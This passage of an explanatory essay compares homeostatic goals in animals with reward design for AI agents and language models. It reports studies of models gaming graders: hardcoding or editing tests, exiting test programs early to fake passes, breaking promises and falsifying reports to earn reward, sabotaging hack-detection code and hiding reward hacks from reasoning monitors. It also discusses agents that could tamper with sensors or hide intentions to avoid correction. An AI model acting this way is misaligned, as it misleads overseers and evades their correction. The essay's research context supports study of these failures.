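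Another task had no set points. The models could divide up to 10 units per step between two totals. They earned diminishing rewards for each total and lost points if the totals grew apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the first total, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, the penalty on the last step alone was 460 points, more than the roughly 254 points the model had earned for both totals in the whole run. A hint that balance was necessary improved performance, but some runs still failed.

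Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may default to assuming that more is better, or their training may have added different rewards together, which can favour pursuing one goal and ignoring the rest. The models may also have copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The worst run fits this last explanation well, because near the end the model added 310, 315, 320 and then 325 to the second quantity. A model trying to maximise the quantity could have added a million at once. The abstract of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, but does not explain why the problem arises only with several objectives.

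The tests have other limits. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading the logs and published selected examples, but didn't state how often each failure occurred. Most importantly, the models received their goals as instructions, not through training with a homeostatic reward. The results show that a system can understand a bounded goal and still not act on it, but not what training with such a reward would do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend trying such training.

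### Choosing the variables and set points

Natural selection fitted animals' set points over many generations, whereas an artificial agent gets its set points from a programmer. If the programmer sets them too high, the agent behaves like a maximiser. Suppose the website's designers give revenue and engagement set points of 8 each. The squares add up to 128, more than the 100 available, so the site can't reach both. The closest it can get is the same result the maximiser reached, about 7.1 on each with nothing left for diversity or well-being.

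Programmers may also reward the wrong variable. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere before it can reach the goal again. If the programmer also gives it a twentieth of M for every step it spends at a useful stopping point on the way, the agent earns the most reward by staying there forever, provided the journey back to the goal takes more than about 20 steps.

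A programmer could use a reward for a fall in drive to get an agent to charge its battery without making it stay at the charger to collect more reward. However the agent behaves, the rewards add up to no more than its starting drive, so the average reward over a long life is close to zero.

Designers can also revise the goals as they learn what they left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, regular revision can keep improving the world if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change things faster than people can respond. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged between revisions, the process can reach the best possible state.

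Neth objects that to revise the proxy in this way, people would have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop the system whenever things get worse and try a better proxy. This requires only that people notice the decline and that the system doesn't prevent them from switching it off. Bounded goals might make this easier, because a system that has met its goals has less reason to keep changing the world while people work out what has gone wrong. But if the harm appears only after a delay, a system that has met its goals may already have caused it.

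### Deceiving the sensor

A homeostatic agent responds to a measurement of its state, and that measurement can be wrong. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, for example, an animal is rewarded as soon as it eats, according to what the taste suggests the food contains.

This reopens the loophole that the original formula closed. If an agent at a water level of 90 drinks 5 units of something that tastes like water but doesn't hydrate it, it earns 75, as before. Its level is still 90, so the next 5 units earn another 75, and a hundred such drinks earn 7,500. Rewards and losses cancel only if both depend on the same measurement. A programmer could restore the cancellation by checking the agent's real level later and taking back any reward for hydration that didn't happen. The second wave of dopamine in mice, about ten minutes after drinking, may do something similar.

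An agent that can alter its own sensor poses a harder problem. If it fixes the reading at the set point of 100, its measured deviation is zero from then on. Real drinking can't do better, and random disturbances will usually make it do worse. Under the formula, direct triggering is therefore the best available policy. A set point removes the reason to push the reading ever higher, but an agent might still work to stop anyone from repairing the sensor.

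One reply is to use several independent sensors, as the body does with the mouth, the gut and the blood, so that the agent would have to falsify all their readings. Another is to have the agent regulate something it needs to keep running. A robot that wrongly registers its battery as full will still stop when the battery is empty, so the error can't last. This doesn't help if the variable belongs to someone else. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a homeostatic measurement might come from another body, such as a person's. If an agent responsible for a patient's temperature altered the thermometer, the patient would suffer and the agent would be unaffected.

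### Guarding a satisfied goal

An agent that has reached its set point still has a reason to make sure it stays there. Its reward depends on future deviations as well as present ones, which is why the simulated agent shivered before it was cold. A more capable agent could take much larger precautions, such as storing far more water than it needs or preventing people from turning off the supply.

Suppose that at each step an agent has a one in a thousand chance of being 10 units short of water. If deviation is measured as squared distance, the shortage counts as 100, so the expected deviation is 0.1 per step, and the agent can gain no more than that by removing the risk. It would therefore give up only a little to be safer, whereas a maximiser might find a use for any quantity of water. But if the agent had to give up nothing, it would take a precaution even for a gain of 0.001.

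Programmers could therefore penalize precautions, for instance by also giving the agent a set point for energy. They could also leave small deviations unpenalized, or make the agent discount the future more heavily. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal that cares less about the future will prepare less for it, so heavier discounting would also make the agent worse at preparing for real shortages. A penalty deters only precautions that use something the programmer thought to count. Penalizing energy use might stop an agent from digging a second well, but not from locking the first one, which takes little energy.

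## Graded rewards in the training of language models

A language model gets most of its reward from a grader, a program or another model that scores its answers, rather than from a measurement of its own state, as a robot with a battery gauge does. The score doesn't depend on the state of a body, as extrinsic drives do, or on what the model has learned to predict, as intrinsic drives do, so it belongs to neither group.

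### How a score becomes a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the model's behaviour. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes two main sources of reward. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, people compared answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions became the reward. More recent training also uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. According to Lambert, current training uses about a million environments.

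Suppose developers want a function that finds the median of any list of numbers. A checker runs the model's program on 20 lists and gives a reward of 1 if every answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The target is a function that works on any list, and the proxy is being right on those 20. A program that passes usually works on other lists too, because writing a working function is the obvious way to pass, but a program that merely stores the 20 expected answers gets the same reward.

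In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each score r with the others in the group:

A = (r − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Like the error signal of dopamine neurons, A measures how much better an outcome was than usual. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets an A of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one passing program computes the median and the other has stored the answers, training strengthens both equally. If all eight attempts pass, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

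Human preferences are also a proxy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will lead to it. Someone who wants accurate answers may prefer ones with many references, because references usually indicate care. A model trained on that preference could learn to add references without becoming more accurate.

### Learning shortcuts

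*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems among the things current models routinely do to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate flaws, such as a score the model could tamper with or a task in which it evaluated itself. Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

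How quickly a shortcut spreads depends on how common it already is and how much better it scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection AI, borrows from population genetics to describe this. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of training increases its weight by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training method. When the behaviour has a single alternative, its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's) therefore change in proportion to π(1 − π)g. Here g is the difference between their average scores, in standard deviations.

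Rarity slows this process more than it slows natural selection. In a simple genetic model, a favourable gene's odds grow by the same factor each generation, however rare the gene is. Under the formula above, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1 per cent of attempts grow about 25 times more slowly than those of an equally advantageous behaviour found in half of them. Reflection's researchers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, and that including its advantage improved the predictions.

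A shortcut has the largest advantage on hard tasks. Suppose the shortcut always passes but the model still rarely uses it, and an honest attempt passes with probability p. Then the shortcut's advantage is g = √((1 − p)/p), which is 0.23 if honest attempts pass 95 per cent of the time and 4.4 if they pass 5 per cent of the time. A model is therefore most likely to learn to cheat from tasks far beyond its ability, provided it happens to find a way to cheat.

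Evaluators also catch models cheating after training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. But a cheating rate doesn't show why a model cheats, or whether one that rarely cheats would do so more often if it were sure nobody was checking.

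### Seeking whatever the grader rewards

A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may have no notion of reward, as Turner argued about trained agents in general. Another model might work out what the grader rewards in each new task and do that, which is called *reward-seeking*. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of "fitness-seeking" motivations, borrowing "fitness" from biology to mean success in training and evaluation.

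A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite style, while the other copy read the reverse. The articles described only these preferences, so that the models couldn't simply imitate an account of how AI systems behave. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure of reward-seeking is

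R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for).

The test needs a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. In earlier tests with documents about a single authority, models inferred that the other authorities must want the same thing, so a model that followed the grader could have been trying to please users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and mostly identified which was which. They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the model's choices changed much less during training, so it had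 not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

Another experiment tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

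| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise at a rate close to the 87 per cent in the table. Telling it that the grader valued honesty therefore made it much more honest, but this honesty depended on the grader. A similar difference appeared in a second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports.

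Shortcuts and reward-seeking can also develop together. Redwood Research had trained versions of two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. When choosing between two coding styles, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models that cheated had learned something more general than how to edit them, though to very different degrees.

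The o3 result comes from one training run, and the trend was weak or uncertain in some kinds of task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Some training may not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result in a new model may only mean that the documents did not suit it.

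### Does varied training favour reward-seekers?

A model trained on one kind of task can do well by learning tricks specific to that task, but those tricks are less useful when it trains on a thousand kinds. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and his co-authors develop a mathematical account of how traits spread in training. Their account predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

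A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows why this might happen. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't:

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the probability of reasoning about reward, s is the average reward of attempts that do, and l is the average reward of attempts that rely on local skill. If s is larger than l, training increases p. It also increases l as the model practises, and if l catches up first, reward-seeking may never become common.

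The variety of training tasks affects whether a model comes to rely on local skills, each suited to one kind of task, or on a general habit of reasoning about the grader. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. With one kind of task, the local skill gets nearly all the practice. With 1,000 kinds, each local skill gets about ten attempts, while the habit of reasoning about the grader can benefit from all 10,000 if it carries over between tasks. In the simulations, the rarer this habit was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over.

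The argument depends on reward-seeking carrying over from one task to another, but good reasoning also works across tasks, as does trying to do what the user wants, as long as graders reward it. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended, or where guessing what the grader will reward is easier than solving the problem. Better graders should therefore reduce this advantage, even in very varied training.

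### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Monte MacDiarmid and his colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether cheating leads to other bad behaviour in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had not yet learned to chat, taught it about hacks through documents or instructions, and trained it on real coding tasks where those hacks worked. One hack ended the test program early with a signal that every test had passed.

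Once the model had learned to hack its rewards, it also behaved worse in situations outside its training. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the hacks worked better, as did safety training on more varied situations.

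One remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers state in the training instructions that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The grader rewarded the same hacks with or without permission, so the reward alone cannot have determined what else the model learned. Perhaps a model learns that it is a system that defies its developers when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Inoculation does not repair the grader, however, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

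### Penalising the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. Developers could also penalise a model for planning a shortcut in that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any released model.

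Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

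If those features of the solutions reflect the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. The frequency of hacking terms therefore exaggerated the improvement even in the hacks the model mentioned. The penalty was meant to make the model take fewer shortcuts, but it acted on a proxy, how much the model wrote about them. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

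### How far the comparison with animals holds

Animals and language models can both learn to pursue a proxy whenever it is easier to obtain than the target. A model that edits the tests used to grade it resembles a rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation, since both act on the mechanism that produces the reward. In thirst, the gut checks the mouth's early signal that the animal has drunk water. Developers can add a similar check by running a model's program on hidden tests after it passes the visible ones, and basing the reward on both.

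A language model has no body to keep alive. A mouse that drinks salt water becomes more dehydrated, and its brain can detect this. If a model writes a program that relies on stored answers, the program fails its user but has no effect on the model. Any correction has to come from developers, who must first notice the failure.

The reward also usually stops when training ends. Bats that tried to drink from plastic soon gave up because no water came. A language model in use may notice a mistake within a conversation, but its parameters normally stay fixed, so it can repeat the same shortcut for other users indefinitely. A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict, since it learned to do what a grader rewards and there may no longer be a grader. It might act as though it were still being graded, or it might stop trying to do good work.

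A third difference is that language models have read about how developers train them. The late version of o3 sometimes wrote about what its graders would check, whereas a rat cannot reason about its dopamine neurons. Some models recognised tests of reward-seeking and sided with the user because they thought the evaluators would reward that, so a model's behaviour in such a test can itself be an attempt to earn reward.

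It is unclear whether a model's interest in reward can be satisfied, as thirst can. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give models what they want when doing so takes few resources, on condition that the models behave safely. A model that already had its reward would gain less from overpowering its developers, and its other motives might influence it more. This would work if reward-seeking is like thirst, but less well if it is like the rats' appetite for brain stimulation, which did not fade however much they received.

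### Rewards from measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed training agents on *grounded rewards*, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions rather than from human graders. They object that graders usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a model can't discover good ideas that the graders fail to recognise. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would depend on how the cake tastes, not on an expert's opinion of the recipe. An agent that helps someone get fitter might be rewarded based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and one that teaches a language might be rewarded based on exam results.

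Silver and Sutton don't expect one measurement to be enough, so they suggest a network that combines many into a reward and adjusts the combination according to the user's feedback. If the agent began to pursue the wrong thing, signs of human concern would lead to a correction. Their agents would also keep learning throughout their lives, so they would still receive rewards after deployment.

Grounded rewards, which depend on real outcomes, would keep many of today's shortcuts from being rewarded. A program with 20 stored answers would earn little if its reward depended on whether it worked for customers over the following month. Like the signal from a mouse's blood, such a reward arrives later than a quick check but tracks the intended goal more closely.

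Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this is not enough for a very capable agent. Heart rate, sleep and steps are still proxies for health, and the agent could falsify the readings or force the user to exercise. Making the user's approval the final authority doesn't solve this, because the agent could win approval by deceiving, manipulating or threatening the user. Correcting the reward by trial and error also fails if the agent foresees the correction, since it would have a reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

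These dangers require an agent that plans for future reward, and Turner doubts that training generally produces one. Byrnes has in mind a system that learns throughout its life and plans by predicting reward, which is much closer to what Silver and Sutton propose than to a language model with fixed parameters. The o3 experiment suggests that training on grades can move even a language model somewhat closer to this kind of system.

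Byrnes leaves open the possibility that some reward function could succeed. He thinks people often value kindness and honesty for their own sake because the human brain has inborn social rewards, which make other people's feelings and opinions matter to us. Nobody yet understands those rewards well enough to program them, and he wants researchers to work them out before anyone builds the agents that Silver and Sutton describe.
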